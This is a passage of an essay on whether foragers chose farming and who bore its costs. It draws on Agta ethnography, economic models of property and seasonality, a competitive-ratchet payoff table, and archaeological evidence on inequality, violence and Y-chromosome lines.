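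Officials and missionaries have long urged the Agta to settle, partly so that they can reach schools and clinics. To find out whether settling helps, Page, Minter and colleagues (2017), in *Hunter-gatherer health and development policy*, asked 415 Agta about their recent illnesses. People who lived closer to town had more vaccinations and got treatment more often, but they also reported more illness. Those whom the researchers never saw move camp had 3.3 times the odds of reporting a gut infection. Because most people reported one anyway, the difference in rates is smaller than that figure suggests. If 75 percent of mobile people had symptoms, about 91 percent of settled people would. Some of the difference may also arise because families with sick children are less likely to move.

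Child deaths also explain why foragers' life expectancy looks so low. Kaplan cites a life expectancy at birth of about thirty years for the !Kung, half of whom died in childhood. If those children died at three on average, the other half must have lived to 57 on average:

0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 57 = 30.

Of the 142 Agta adults whom Dyble and colleagues observed, 29 were over fifty. Foraging is dangerous mainly for small children, and the Agta who settled seem to have put their small children at greater risk.

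### Life satisfaction

High life satisfaction in some small-scale societies gives some reason to doubt that foragers would be happier as farmers. Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues (2024), in *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes*, asked 2,966 people at 19 sites how satisfied they were with their lives, from 0 to 10. The average was 6.8. Four sites averaged more than 8, which is as high as the richest countries, although people at most sites had estimated incomes below $1,000 a year. The comparison favors these sites a little, because the survey's wording tends to produce higher scores than the Gallup World Poll question, by about a point in the most recent data.

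These results support Sahlins's view that people can be content with little. They aren't much evidence about foragers, because most of the groups in the survey farmed, herded animals, or combined farming with fishing and hunting. The Tsimane, who hunt more than most of these groups, averaged 6.3. The team also sampled only villages with more than twenty households, which would have left out most Agta camps, since these have seven houses on average according to *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling*.

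*Happy just because* found satisfaction only slightly above neutral in three Indigenous societies, but warns that people in different cultures express happiness differently. *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* describes data on happiness in traditional societies as remarkably scarce. Nobody has shown that foragers are generally happier or unhappier than neighboring farmers. Optimists therefore lack evidence that displaced foragers gave up miserable lives, though those lives may not have been happy either.

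### Fish for rice

Foragers and farmers often have good reason to trade. The Agta in the camps with trade records sold or bartered about 28 percent of their foraged food by weight, including half of the meat and fish. Dyble and colleagues report that the Agta received roughly a kilogram of rice for a kilogram of fish, which gave them about 3.5 times as many calories as they traded away. For a kilogram of meat they received 1.4 kilograms of rice, or about 2.5 times the calories. The farmers got protein they would otherwise have had to catch or raise, and the Agta got starch without having to find it in the forest.

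Agta men also dive for lobsters for particular buyers and climb into caves for the nests of swiftlets, which middlemen sell to China as a delicacy (Minter 2017, *Mobility and Sedentarization among the Philippine Agta*). Some Agta clear land for farmers or help with the rice harvest in return for part of the crop.

In the Ituri forest of the northeastern Congo, Mbuti and Efe foragers bring villagers meat and honey and work in their gardens. In return they get bananas, cassava and iron tools. An Efe family traditionally deals with one family of Lese farmers, and their children inherit the tie. The two peoples are not equals. Efe women sometimes marry Lese men, but Lese women hardly ever marry Efe men. The children of these marriages usually grow up as farmers, so the foragers are absorbed into the farming population.

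Farther west, Aka foragers and Ngandu farmers also live in the same forest. *Evidence for the Adaptive Learning Function of Work and Work-Themed Play* reports that the two groups have kept separate customs and ways of getting food. Aka families live in camps of about fifteen related households, share what they forage, and hunt with nets, spears and crossbows. Foragers evidently don't always become farmers when they live near them, even on the same kind of land.

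Something similar may have happened in prehistoric Germany, where foragers and farmers mixed and buried their dead in the same cave, the Blätterhöhle. Foragers still lived in the region more than a thousand years after farming reached it. But we cannot tell from the bones whether the two groups also traded, or whether one worked for the other.

### How partners become patrons

A patron-client relation is a lasting, unequal tie in which one party gives goods or protection and the other gives labour, produce or deference. The Efe's inherited ties to Lese families were partly of this kind, and farmers elsewhere in the Ituri have often spoken of "their" Mbuti as though the Mbuti belonged to them. This claim meant little as long as the Mbuti could go back to the forest when a patron became too demanding.

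Trade can turn into dependence without anyone using force, because the price of fish depends on what each side could do without the other. Suppose an Agta family could dig up 1,500 calories of wild yams in the time it takes to catch a kilogram of fish. It would not fish for the market for less than 1,500 calories of rice. If settlers then cleared the forest where the yams grow, the family would accept anything above the 1,000 calories in the fish itself. A farmer who used to pay 3,500 calories of rice could pay less than a third of that, and the family would still choose to sell because it would be better off doing so, though it would be much poorer than before.

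The yams are an invented example, but Minter describes similar changes. Farming communities in the region have expanded rapidly over the past century, increasing competition for land and forest products. Hunting now contributes less to the Agta's food and income. Agta and outside rattan cutters have used up the nearby supplies, so people have to travel farther for each load. As foraging brings in less, a day's work in someone else's rice field becomes more attractive, and the farmer has less need to pay well for it.

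### Why some arrangements lasted

Coexistence lasted longest where farmers didn't want the land. In the northern part of Agta country, steep forest and a lack of coastal roads kept most settlers away, and much of the area has been a 360,000-hectare national park since 1997. Minter notes that the authorities barely enforce the park's rules but thinks its creation has probably slowed the damage. Farther south, on the San Ildefonso peninsula, fewer than 300 Agta lived as mobile foragers until roads, logging and immigrants arrived. In under fifty years, they became landless labourers in villages. The San of Bushmanland lost their refuge in a similar way. The northern Agta may lose theirs too, because the government has approved a road through their area and influential outsiders are claiming land along the coast.

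Foragers also fared better if they supplied something that farmers could not easily get elsewhere. Fish, game and honey gave villagers a reason to keep foragers nearby and in the forest. Labour is a weaker basis for coexistence, since a farmer can hire someone else. Some farmers also prefer workers who have no choice, such as the captive San "apprentices" at the Cape.

Being useful therefore protected foragers much better when they could leave. According to Minter, Agta families commonly respond to tension with farmers, or with each other, by moving camp. This limits how badly a farmer can treat them, because he may lose his fish suppliers overnight. But families prefer to stay where they have relatives, and beyond a certain distance they struggle to understand the local Agta language. Pressure to settle reduces their options further. A family with a plank house, a child in school and a regular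 employer has more to lose by leaving, even if it is ill more often than its relatives in the forest.

It is hard to tell which of these conditions mattered most, because they all depended on the forest. The forest supplied the goods that farmers wanted and gave foragers a refuge, and nobody grew rice there while it stood. When loggers and settlers cleared it, foragers lost their trade, their refuge and their land at the same time. This may be why arrangements that had lasted for centuries sometimes ended within one lifetime.

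### Living foragers and ancient ones

Living foragers have as long a history as everyone else, and many have traded with farmers for centuries, so they are not relics of the Stone Age. Kelly (2013), in *The Lifeways of Hunter-Gatherers*, also rejects the idea that they fit any single type, whether Palaeolithic survivor, affluent idler or downtrodden labourer. A result from the Agta may not hold for the !Kung, and results from either may not hold for the foragers of Neolithic Denmark.

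Some differences between living and ancient foragers make ancient lives look worse than they were. As Sahlins argued, farmers and then industrial economies took the best land, which left most surviving foragers in deserts, dense forests and the Arctic. The Ertebølle people had a rich coast and may have eaten far better than the !Kung. Others make them look better. The Agta get more than twice as many calories by selling a fish as by eating it, and no forager could do that before there were farmers. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and the small size of today's groups makes it harder to find out. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* points out that most have too few people to test what causes differences in health.

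The most serious problem in studying coexistence is that researchers can only visit peoples who survived. *Alcohol consumption, life history and extinction risk among Raute hunter–gatherers from Nepal* reports that most of the forager groups of Australia and the Andaman Islands have died out. Others settled, stopped foraging and survived as ethnic groups, but some did badly in the process. Among some Evenki groups in China, accidents and suicide caused around 40 percent of recorded deaths in the 1960s. A people who had remote land, useful goods and freedom to move but died of measles would not appear in studies of living foragers, so these advantages may have protected foragers less reliably than the surviving cases suggest.

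## Whether anyone chose farming

People could have chosen farming in at least four senses. A household could decide to plant something. A group could decide to stay in one place and live off stored food. People could accept farming while knowing roughly where it would lead. And foragers whose land farmers wanted could agree to give it up. Premise (3) of the optimist's argument, that displaced foragers fared tolerably or consented, needs this last kind of agreement. But most research on why farming began covers places where nobody yet had farming neighbours, so it deals mainly with the decisions of households and groups.

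### Why a household would plant

The economist Samuel Bowles tested the long-held view that foraging households took up farming because it produced more food for the same work. His paper, *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive* (2011), used figures for 15 cereals grown with hand tools and for five foraging peoples. From each harvest he subtracted the inedible parts, the seed for next year and the grain lost to rot or pests in storage. He then divided the remaining calories by all the hours of work, including husking and grinding, which can take half of a farmer's time or more.

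The farmers averaged 1,041 calories per hour of work and the foragers 1,662. The gap widens slightly after adjustments for the long wait between planting and eating and for the danger of relying on one or two crops.

The estimate is rough, since returns varied a lot among the five foraging peoples and none of the data come from the first farmers. But most of the known biases favour farming. Recent farmers had metal blades and better grain. About 76 percent of a harvest of domesticated einkorn wheat is edible, compared with 46 percent for wild einkorn. The foragers lived mostly on land that farmers hadn't wanted. The main bias against farming is that recent farmers had less land each than the first farmers did, so Bowles raised their yields by 8 percent. The first farmers probably didn't do much better per hour than their foraging neighbours.

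A household might still have planted a little, because its choice depends on the return on its next hour of work, not its average return. Suppose a woman gets 3,000 calories an hour from the best wild foods, but these run out after a few hours and she spends the rest of her time collecting small seeds that yield 700. An hour of planting that yields 1,000 beats an hour of collecting seeds. But as she plants more, she gives up better wild foods, and she should stop well before giving up those that yield 3,000. Bowles finds this argument convincing for gardens but not for farming as a way of life.

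It also predicts more small-scale planting than anthropologists have found. Bowles and Choi (2019), in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, point out that if a little planting was usually worthwhile, most foragers should have done some once the climate allowed it. But among 870 small-scale societies that anthropologists described, mostly in the mid-twentieth century, 23 percent got at most 15 percent of their food from farming and another 23 percent got at least 85 percent. Only 21 percent got between 35 and 65 percent. Foragers everywhere know that plants grow from seeds, so ignorance doesn't explain why some didn't plant.

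### The problem of keeping a harvest

Bowles and Choi think that sharing food hindered farming. They describe two men of the Batek, a foraging people in Malaysia, who came across cultivated rice and planted some in their group's territory. The other Batek harvested it and felt obliged to share it with the whole group, as Batek do with any large amount of food. The two men had chosen to farm, but they gave up because this sharing made it not worth their while.

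To see how such a group could ever change, Bowles and Choi model people who meet in pairs, each with some food. Those who follow the sharing rule split everything equally and fight anyone known for refusing to share. Owners keep what they produced and fight to defend it. They usually leave other people's food alone, but with probability *μ* they dispute who it belongs to. If the food is worth *v* and losing a fight costs *c*, which is more than *v*, then owning pays better than sharing only when the proportion of owners in the group exceeds

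[*v*(1 − *μ*) + *c*(1 + *μ*)] ÷ 2*c*.

With *v* = 10 and *c* = 20, the threshold is 87.5 percent (18 households out of 20) if owners dispute half of all claims, and 77.5 percent (16 households) if they dispute only a tenth. A lone owner in a sharing group always does badly. Roughly the same thing happened to the Batek men, though they didn't fight.

Crops lower the threshold because it is easier to see who owns them. One hectare of early European wheat, which a family can watch over, could supply more than two thirds of the calories for a family of five, while a comparable foraging group uses about 6,000 hectares per family. In the proposed sequence, the climate steadied, and some foragers settled beside unusually rich wild food and came to own houses and stores. Once most people respected such property, they could extend the same rule to crops. Farming was then worthwhile even if it yielded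 less per hour of work, because a farming family could keep its food with fewer fights.

WWNO's *Why Humans Took Up Farming* (2013), a public radio report on an earlier version of this theory, explains in its headline that people "Like To Own Stuff". The model does not require people to like owning things. In the model, owners want to avoid losing their food and would be happy to share if everyone else did.

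The Santa Fe Institute (2013) reported that Bowles and Choi thought farming and private property had developed together, each depending on the other. By 2019 they thought it more likely that property came first. At Abu Hureyra in Syria, one of the earliest farming villages, people had settled down to hunt migrating gazelles before they farmed. At Huaca Prieta in Peru, they had fished with nets and floats that families or individuals probably owned. People in California owned boats, stores and bead money but never took up farming, so property was evidently not enough to lead to it. Property is also the hardest part of the theory to check, because a storage pit seldom shows who had a right to the grain.

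### Whether groups decided to settle

In the version of the model with random experiments, a group changes its rules only when enough people happen to break them at once. This might eventually happen among a dozen families, but Bowles and Choi admit that it would take far too long in a village of a hundred families. They suggest that people in such villages may have discussed changing the rules. Large buildings at Mureybet in Syria, which archaeologists now think were for meetings and rituals, fit this suggestion, though they don't show what people discussed there. If the suggestion is right, some groups chose farming in a fairly full sense, by deliberation among people of similar standing.

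At least nobody seems to have ordered them to farm. In southwestern Asia, people domesticated cereals about 11,500 years ago, and the first state appeared about 6,000 years later. Burials and houses at Abu Hureyra show no sign of rulers or of growing inequality. (Later states did coerce farmers, but that was long after farming began.)

Groups may also have had a good reason to settle before they farmed. In *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (2024), Andrea Matranga argues that they wanted to stop going hungry for part of every year. As the ice age ended, slow changes in the Earth's orbit made the seasons more extreme in the Northern Hemisphere. Moving helps if food is scarce in one place but plentiful in another. If winter is bad everywhere, storing the summer's surplus makes more sense, and people who do that have to stay near their stores.

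In Matranga's model, a band can settle on a hill and store food, or it can spend summer on the hill and winter in a valley. The settled band eats 1 unit in each season. The mobile band eats 1 + *σ* in summer and 1 − *σ* + *γ* in winter, where *σ* measures how extreme the seasons are and *γ* how much moving helps. Because hunger hurts more than a feast helps, the model compares the two lives by multiplying the summer and winter amounts instead of adding them. With *γ* = 0.2 and mild seasons (*σ* = 0.4), the mobile band eats 1.4 and then 0.8. The product is 1.12, more than the settled band's 1. With harsher seasons (*σ* = 0.8), it eats 1.8 and then 0.4, and the product falls to 0.72. The mobile band would then do better to settle, even though it still eats 2.2 units a year, 10 percent more than the settled band.

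This explanation is attractive because people could have chosen sensibly and still ended up shorter. It also predicts that farmers should have fewer Harris lines, the dense lines that can form inside the long bones when a child starves for a while, recovers and has a growth spurt. In the central Ohio valley, mobile foragers averaged 11 lines, while the first farmers were about three centimetres shorter and averaged 4. The lines became rarer in five of seven such comparisons. Like other marks on bone, however, they record only the hunger that children survived.

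The evidence from climate is suggestive but thin. Across the world, places with an 8°C larger gap between summer and winter temperatures took up farming 1,000 years earlier according to the paper's introduction, or 1,500 years earlier according to its main results. But the data include only seven independent inventions of farming, and the link between seasons and invention is no longer statistically significant without the places that never adopted farming, though a link with the date of settling remains. Matranga checked the order of events in each of the seven regions. The Middle East, northern China and the Sahel fit the theory well. In Mexico, people grew some crops before they settled, so the desire to store food can't have been the usual first step there.

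The model also doesn't show that groups made a decision. It treats the band as one person, but members of a real band would have gained and lost different things by settling. *The Socioecology of Territory Size and a "Work-Around" Hypothesis* gives more weight to such conflicts. It proposes that population growth or raiding pushed foragers into larger groups, where they quarrelled more over who got what, and that farming let them cooperate while each household kept control of its own food. Like Bowles and Choi's theory, this hypothesis explains farming as a solution to a social problem and does not require it to have produced more food per hour than foraging. On any of these accounts, people who settled had reasons they could have understood at the time.

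### Population pressure and competition

Mark Cohen, who co-edited the 1984 book on early farmers' health, argued in *The Food Crisis in Prehistory* (1977) that people farmed because they had to. In his account, foragers gradually filled the world, ran short of the foods they preferred, turned to less attractive ones, and finally had to grow their own to get enough to eat.

Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, object that populations grow much too fast for this. They use the standard equation for growth that slows as land fills up. If a population starts at a fraction *z*₀ of what the land can support and grows at a rate *r* when food is plentiful, the time it takes to reach a fraction *z* is

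(1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*z*(1 − *z*₀) ÷ *z*₀(1 − *z*)].

A population that starts at 1 percent of the limit and grows at 1 percent a year reaches 99 percent of the limit in 100 × ln(9,801), or about 920 years. Modern humans existed for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed. If crowding was enough to make people farm, they should have started much earlier.

The limited evidence on population just before farming doesn't support Cohen either. Bowles and Choi cite work on burials by Bocquet-Appel and others, which suggests that the population of the Levant was steady or falling for almost eight centuries before farming began. Scarcity may still have played some part, since a population can run short of food without growing, but the idea of a slow worldwide build-up of population is much harder to defend.

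Richerson and colleagues use climate to explain when farming began. Ice cores from Greenland show that temperatures during the last ice age swung sharply, sometimes within a decade or two. The air was also drier in many places and held less carbon dioxide, so plants grew less. Floods and droughts that now come once a century might have come once a decade. Farmers can't work out which crops to rely on if the best choice keeps changing. About 11,600 years ago, the climate became warmer, wetter and far steadier, and farming became possible.

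Richerson and colleagues also argue that farming then became compulsory in the long run, through what they call a competitive ratchet. Farmers get more food from each hectare, though not necessarily from each hour of work, so their groups grow larger and can push out neighbours who use land less intensively. Farmers also hunt the game and gather the plants that those neighbours depend on. Each group that takes up farming puts pressure on the next, and the process rarely reverses.

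A table shows how such a ratchet could leave everyone worse off. In it, two neighbouring groups can each forage or farm. The numbers are invented and stand for how well an average member of each group lives, with the row group's result first.

| | Neighbour forages | Neighbour farms |
|---|---|---|
| Group forages | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| Group farms | 12, 5 | 7, 7 |

If both groups forage, both live fairly well. A group that farms alone has to work harder, but it grows, takes over the best land and hunts its neighbour's game, so its payoff is 12 and its neighbour's is 5. If both farm, neither gains land from the other, but both have more work and more people to feed, so each gets 7.

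Suppose two neighbouring groups each choose between foraging and farming. If its neighbour forages, a group gets 10 by foraging and 12 by farming. If its neighbour farms, it gets 5 by foraging and 7 by farming. Each group does better by farming whatever the other does, so both farm and get 7, although both could have had 10 by foraging. Many people describe the race between AI companies in the same way. The two groups could promise each other to keep foraging, but each would gain by breaking the promise, and they would need similar promises from every other group within reach and from later generations.

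The result depends heavily on the payoff of 12 for a group that farms while its neighbour forages. Bowles's estimate suggests that a group with plenty of land and no farming neighbours might have lost by farming, at least at first. Suppose the payoff is 9 instead. A group whose neighbour forages now does better by foraging too, getting 10 rather than 9, but a group whose neighbour farms still does better by farming, getting 7 rather than 5. Both groups can then go on foraging until a run of bad years or a change in rules about sharing leads one of them to farm. The other then has reason to follow, and neither has reason to go back alone.

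This second version seems closer to the evidence. It helps explain why so few groups started farming on their own and why farming usually spread once some had. Australia had good land for several crops that people grew in nearby New Guinea, and its foragers borrowed other techniques from farmers in the region, but they were still foraging when Captain Cook arrived in 1770. "Compulsory in the long run" is hard to test if the long run can last more than 11,000 years. "Compulsory" fits better where a farming population was already expanding, as in Neolithic Europe.

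Neither version requires anyone to have considered whether farming would make them better off. Farming took centuries to cross a region, and few people would have noticed the change in their own lifetimes. As Bowles suggests, groups that farmed could have left more descendants than groups that didn't, even if each member was worse off.

### Whether people could go back

Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens*, probably the most widely read account of the subject, describes farming as a trap that people entered gradually. They camped a little longer near the wild wheat, then scattered some grain, then hoed and weeded. They expected each change to bring a little more food. The extra food supported more children, and feeding them required the next change. By the time the drawbacks were clear, nobody remembered living differently.

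Population growth makes this a trap. Suppose a valley supports 100 foragers, who begin to farm and grow by 0.5 percent a year. After a little over three centuries there are 500 of them, but the valley's wild food would still feed only 100. The original families could have given up farming in any bad year, but their descendants could do so only if most of them left or died. No one ever chose between the original foraging life and the farming life that eventually replaced it.

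David Graeber and David Wengrow disagree with this picture in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021). They argue that people farmed on and off for thousands of years, as it suited them, and took care not to depend on it. Their best evidence is the slow pace of domestication. According to experiments that Bowles cites, wild cereals can become fully domesticated in fewer than ten human generations if people harvest and resow them consistently, but rice in China may have taken as long as 5,000 years. If people had fallen into a trap, they should have domesticated their crops faster.

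Domestication may have been slow because growers kept taking fresh seed from wild stands, or lost their crops to neighbours, as the Batek men did, so its slowness doesn't show that anyone was playing at farming. The historian Walter Scheidel has objected that Graeber and Wengrow give free choice too large a role and material conditions too small a one, and therefore can't explain why so many societies ended up farming. He seems right about that eventual outcome. But Graeber and Wengrow may well be closer to the truth than Harari about farming's first few thousand years, because early growers were few and still had wild food to go back to.

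Many people who tried farming or herding did go back to foraging. At Ohalo II, by the Sea of Galilee, people harvested and apparently cultivated wild cereals 23,000 years ago, but archaeologists have found nothing comparable in the area from the next 8,000 years. Foragers in the Libyan Sahara kept Barbary sheep for a time and then stopped. The Natufians, who had settled in villages and may have grown some cereals, returned to a mobile life when the climate turned cold and erratic about 12,900 years ago, so this was hardly a free choice. Some archaeologists think the cold instead pushed them into their first serious cultivation, though Richerson and colleagues doubt it and the dates are too imprecise to be sure.

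A few established farming peoples later went back to foraging, at least in part. In much of Britain, Neolithic people largely gave up cereals about 5,300 years ago and returned to gathering hazelnuts, though they kept their cattle and pigs. The Cheyenne grew maize in villages near the edge of the Great Plains until the eighteenth century, when they left their fields because horses had made bison much easier to hunt. People could evidently go back when something else could feed everyone.

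Other foragers knew about farming and declined it. The Ertebølle people of Denmark lived near farmers for about a thousand years without becoming farmers, and the archaeologists Marek Zvelebil and Peter Rowley-Conwy argued that fishing and hunting on such coasts fed people well enough. The botanist Jack Harlan, who harvested wild einkorn with a flint sickle to see how much work it took, concluded that farming is "not so attractive that gatherers are likely to take it up on sight".

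The Hadza, about a thousand foragers in northern Tanzania, have rejected farming. British officials tried to settle them as farmers before independence, and Tanzania's government tried again in the 1960s. The anthropologist Frank Marlowe has described how disease spread in the settlements and most of the Hadza went back to the bush. They may have objected to the crowding and the officials as much as to farming itself, but they had seen farming up close and left when they could.

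These refusals make farming look more like a real choice for the people who took it up, since other foragers in similar positions decided differently. But refusing depended on having land that farmers had not taken. The Hadza had dry country that few farmers wanted, and the Ertebølle people had a rich coast until farmers took it.

### What adopters knew and what displaced foragers agreed to

The evidence that people chose farming in the places where it began is fairly good for households and somewhat weaker for groups. These first farmers knew the plants, had wild food to fall back on, and had no ruler making them farm. In the longer-run version of Matranga's model, families who settle to escape winter hunger do escape it within a year, but because hunger no longer limits births, their population grows until, generations later, the average person eats less than a mobile forager did. The first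 farmers could not have knowingly accepted that outcome, let alone epidemics, empires or antibiotics. Hanson may be right that people would have voted against such changes if they had foreseen them, but no one ever had the information to make that decision.

Descendants had even less choice. Someone born into a village of 500, in a valley where wild food could feed 100, could choose what to plant but not whether the village farmed.

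Displaced foragers faced a different decision from that of the first adopters. Richerson and colleagues write that advancing farmers might offer them a good price for their land, a persuasive example of how to get richer, or a choice between fleeing, submitting and fighting a much larger group. Foragers who took the price or followed the example consented in some sense, and many probably did so in the eastern Maghreb, where local people took up herding and kept most of their ancestry. In most of Europe, LaPolice and colleagues' estimates suggest that at most a small minority joined the farmers. Surviving records, such as those from the Cape, include plain refusals like Koerikei's.

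Even foragers who took up farming willingly had often already lost the better option. In the table, a group whose neighbour farms can have 5 by foraging or 7 by farming, so it sensibly farms. This does not mean it agreed to give up the 10 it had before the neighbour began farming, because that was no longer available. A family at Abu Hureyra that decided to sow rye or wheat was choosing for itself, and perhaps for its children, but it could not consent for people in Denmark who would lose their coast more than 5,000 years later.

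## Who bore the costs of farming and who gained

A family that sowed grain at Abu Hureyra lived much as its neighbours did. Six thousand years later, southwestern Asia had kings, tenants and slaves, most of whom probably descended from early farmers. Premise (2) of the optimist's argument is that the outcome of farming was good, but an outcome can be good on average even if farming did many people more harm than good.

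### What house sizes show about wealth

Nobody recorded what early farmers owned, so archaeologists compare the floor areas of their houses. They summarise the differences within a settlement with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 if all the houses are the same size and approaches 1 if one household has nearly everything. One way to calculate it is

*G* = (average difference between two houses) ÷ (2 × average house size).

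Suppose a hamlet has five houses of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 square metres. The average difference between two houses is 10 square metres, and the average house size is 20. The Gini is the average difference divided by twice the average size, so it is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. If the houses measured 10, 10, 15, 20 and 45 square metres instead, the total would be the same but the Gini would be 0.40.

The archaeologist Timothy Kohler and his colleagues applied this measure to 63 sites. According to Washington State University's *Charting wealth inequality across millennia* (2017), the median Gini was 0.17 for foragers, 0.27 for small-scale farmers and 0.35 for larger farming societies. The highest estimate for the ancient Old World was 0.59, compared with about 0.80 for the United States in 2000. But the American figure covers all wealth, while the ancient one is based on house sizes, which probably understate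 differences in wealth, so the real gap may be smaller.

In *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies* (2025), Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues extended the work to 1,173 sites and 47,019 dwellings. They dated each site by how long farming had been common in the area.

| Time since farming became common locally | Sites | Average Gini |
|---|---|---|
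| Before farming, or no farming | 121 | 0.22 |
| Up to 1,500 years | 367 | 0.25 |
| 1,500 to 3,000 years | 335 | 0.33 |
| 3,000 to 4,500 years | 241 | 0.34 |
| More than 4,500 years | 103 | 0.37 |

Inequality hardly rose in the first 1,500 years, or about sixty generations. The later rise is less certain than the table suggests, because the rows cover different places. About a third of the sites in the third row are in central Mexico, and about two thirds of those in the fourth are in Britain. *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions* (Kerig, Crema and colleagues, 2025) provides separate support for the slow start. It compared the 2,000 years before and after people took up crops, herding and draught animals, and found no clear rise in inequality after any of them. Some regions had too few sites for a firm conclusion, but western Asia had enough to suggest that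 inequality had really changed little.

### Why inequality came late

The best-supported explanation is that land became scarce. Where land is plentiful, a household's harvest depends mainly on how much work its members can do. Strength and skill don't differ enormously between households, and parents can't bequeath them to their children. Once good land runs short, families who hold it can pass it on, and people without it have to work for them.

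Bogaard, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *Labor, land, and the global dynamics of economic inequality*, tested this by sorting sites according to whether labour or land limited production. The average Gini was 0.24 at labour-limited sites and 0.39 at land-limited ones, a gap close to that between the two hamlets above. The gap appeared in every major region, though a few regions had only one or two sites of one type. But in western Asia, Europe and South America, land-limited settlements were less unequal if people governed them collectively.

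Draught animals also mattered, because a farmer with oxen can work far more land than one with a hoe. In the Santa Fe Institute's *How a 5000-year-old technology, politics and culture led to modern wealth inequality*, Samuel Bowles compares the ox and plough to "a Neolithic robot, displacing labor and enriching their owners." He and the economic historian Mattia Fochesato argue that inequality rose sharply only about 5,000 years after farming began, and that it lasted only because early states protected the rich from revolt. This fits Kerig and colleagues' finding that draught animals alone made no clear difference. Bowles thinks AI could raise inequality again if elites can concentrate political power and ownership of the technology.

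Large settlements were more unequal than small ones, by about 0.10 on the Gini scale. Isolated hamlets stayed at about 0.25 for thousands of years after farming arrived. Kohler and colleagues suggest that people who moved to bigger places left behind the neighbours with whom they had shared food and favours, along with the customs that had limited inequality.

Farmers who could leave seem to have limited inequality, much as Agta families, by moving camp, limit how badly a patron can treat them. *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin* (Duffy, Wilkes and colleagues, 2025) found no lasting rise in housing inequality in and around Hungary between about 6000 and 1000 BC. Villages grew, became crowded and then broke up as people dispersed. People also buried valuables with the dead, which took them out of circulation, and used spare labour to dig communal ditches. The later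 evidence is thin, with only ten measurable sites from the Middle and Late Bronze Age. But *Wealth inequality in the prehispanic northern US Southwest* (Kohler, Bird and colleagues, 2023) also found more inequality among Pueblo farmers when less unoccupied farmland remained.

Inequality can grow without the poor having less than before. In Asia and Europe, the median house grew over the same millennia in which house sizes became more unequal, so ordinary households gained some space. However, the houses of enslaved people are hard to identify and may be largely missing from these figures.

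### Women's and children's burdens

House sizes also can't show how people shared work and food inside a house. Skeletons provide some direct evidence. At Abu Hureyra, the anthropologist Theya Molleson found women with damaged toes, knees and lower backs, which she attributed to hours of daily kneeling at a grinding stone. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock later compared the arm bones of prehistoric women in central Europe with those of living athletes, and found that Neolithic women's upper arm bones were stronger for their size than those of competitive rowers. Grinding grain is a likely cause, though digging and carrying would also have strengthened their arms.

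These women did the work while having more children than forager women did. Small children probably fared worst, since many of the additional ones died.

Farming may also have separated more women from their relatives. *Patrilineal segmentary systems provide a peaceful explanation for the post-Neolithic Y-chromosome bottleneck* (Guyon, Guez and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of recent societies. Couples usually lived with or near the husband's family in 60 percent of the non-foraging societies and 34 percent of the foraging ones. A wife who has moved to her husband's village has fewer allies if he mistreats her. But nobody knows how common such moves were among the first farmers.

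### Violence among early farmers

Fibiger, Ahlström and colleagues (2023), in *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe*, collected records of 2,363 Neolithic people. The share with a skull injury ranged from 7 percent in France to 17 percent in Denmark. About 3 percent had an unhealed injury, which suggests that it killed them. The true share killed by violence must be higher, since many fatal wounds do not reach bone.

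It is harder to tell whether farmers were more violent than the foragers before them. A catalogue of European foragers lists 46 skull injuries among roughly 2,000 people, or 2.3 percent. But many of these people survive only as fragments. If only one in four had a skull complete enough to check, the rate would be 46 out of 500, or about 9 percent, which is close to the farmers' rate. Fibiger and colleagues still believe that violence rose, partly because British farmers' remains are just as fragmentary, yet 12 percent of their skulls have injuries. In the Levant, as an earlier section described, skull injuries were more common among the foragers. *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* notes that mobile foragers wage war, so farmers can't have invented it.

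Attacks did get larger, because farmers lived in groups big enough for an attacker to kill dozens of people at once, and foragers seldom did. The massacre at Talheim was one of several in central Europe around 5000 BC. *Early Neolithic executions indicated by clustered cranial trauma in the mass grave* reports that killers at Halberstadt in Germany executed a group of people, almost all men from elsewhere, by striking them on the back of the head. At Asparn/Schletz in Austria, archaeologists found the remains of at least 67 people in a ditch, many with unhealed skull wounds. *Large-scale violence in Late Neolithic Western Europe based on expanded skeletal evidence* cautions that some such ditches may contain remains from years of rituals rather than from one attack.

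Women and children were among the dead at these sites. But young women are scarce among the dead at all three places where attackers seem to have destroyed a whole settlement, and Fibiger and colleagues think the attackers took them captive. If so, some women survived but had to join the people who had killed their families.

Fibiger and colleagues suggest that inherited land and livestock made raiding more worthwhile, and that rich men with several wives left other men unable to marry. This explanation may be true of later periods, but it fits the massacres around 5000 BC less well, because differences in house size were generally still small then.

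### The disappearing male lines

Genetic evidence from living people seemed to point to much more killing. Fathers pass the Y chromosome to their sons, and mothers pass mitochondrial DNA to all their children, so geneticists can trace male and female lines separately. Between about 7,000 and 5,000 years ago, the diversity of male lines fell sharply across much of Africa, Europe and Asia, while the diversity of female lines kept growing. At the extreme, the effective population of women was 17 times that of men. Effective population size measures genetic diversity and can fall without any fall in the number of men, so this ratio doesn't mean that one man in 17 had children.

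In *Cultural hitchhiking and competition between patrilineal kin groups explain the post-Neolithic Y-chromosome*, Zeng, Aw and Feldman (2018) proposed that clans fought each other. Suppose 100 men belong to ten clans of ten, and the men in each clan share a Y chromosome inherited from one ancestor. If ten men die at random, every line probably survives, but if the ten are a whole clan, a tenth of the lines disappear. The victors take in the clan's women, so female lines survive. Clan fighting would also explain why the effect ended when chiefdoms and states arose, since rulers tend to suppress feuds among their subjects.

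Zeng and colleagues' simulation assumes that fighting kills 15 percent of men in every generation. Guyon and colleagues doubted this and asked whether the same pattern could arise peacefully. In their model, people belong to their father's clan, some clans have more surviving children than others, and a clan that grows too large splits, with close male relatives staying together. After 100 generations, male effective population size within a village fell about 21-fold without any killing. Adding killing increased this only to 25-fold, although it made the decline much faster at first. With killing but neither unequal growth nor splits along family lines, the fall was only about twofold.

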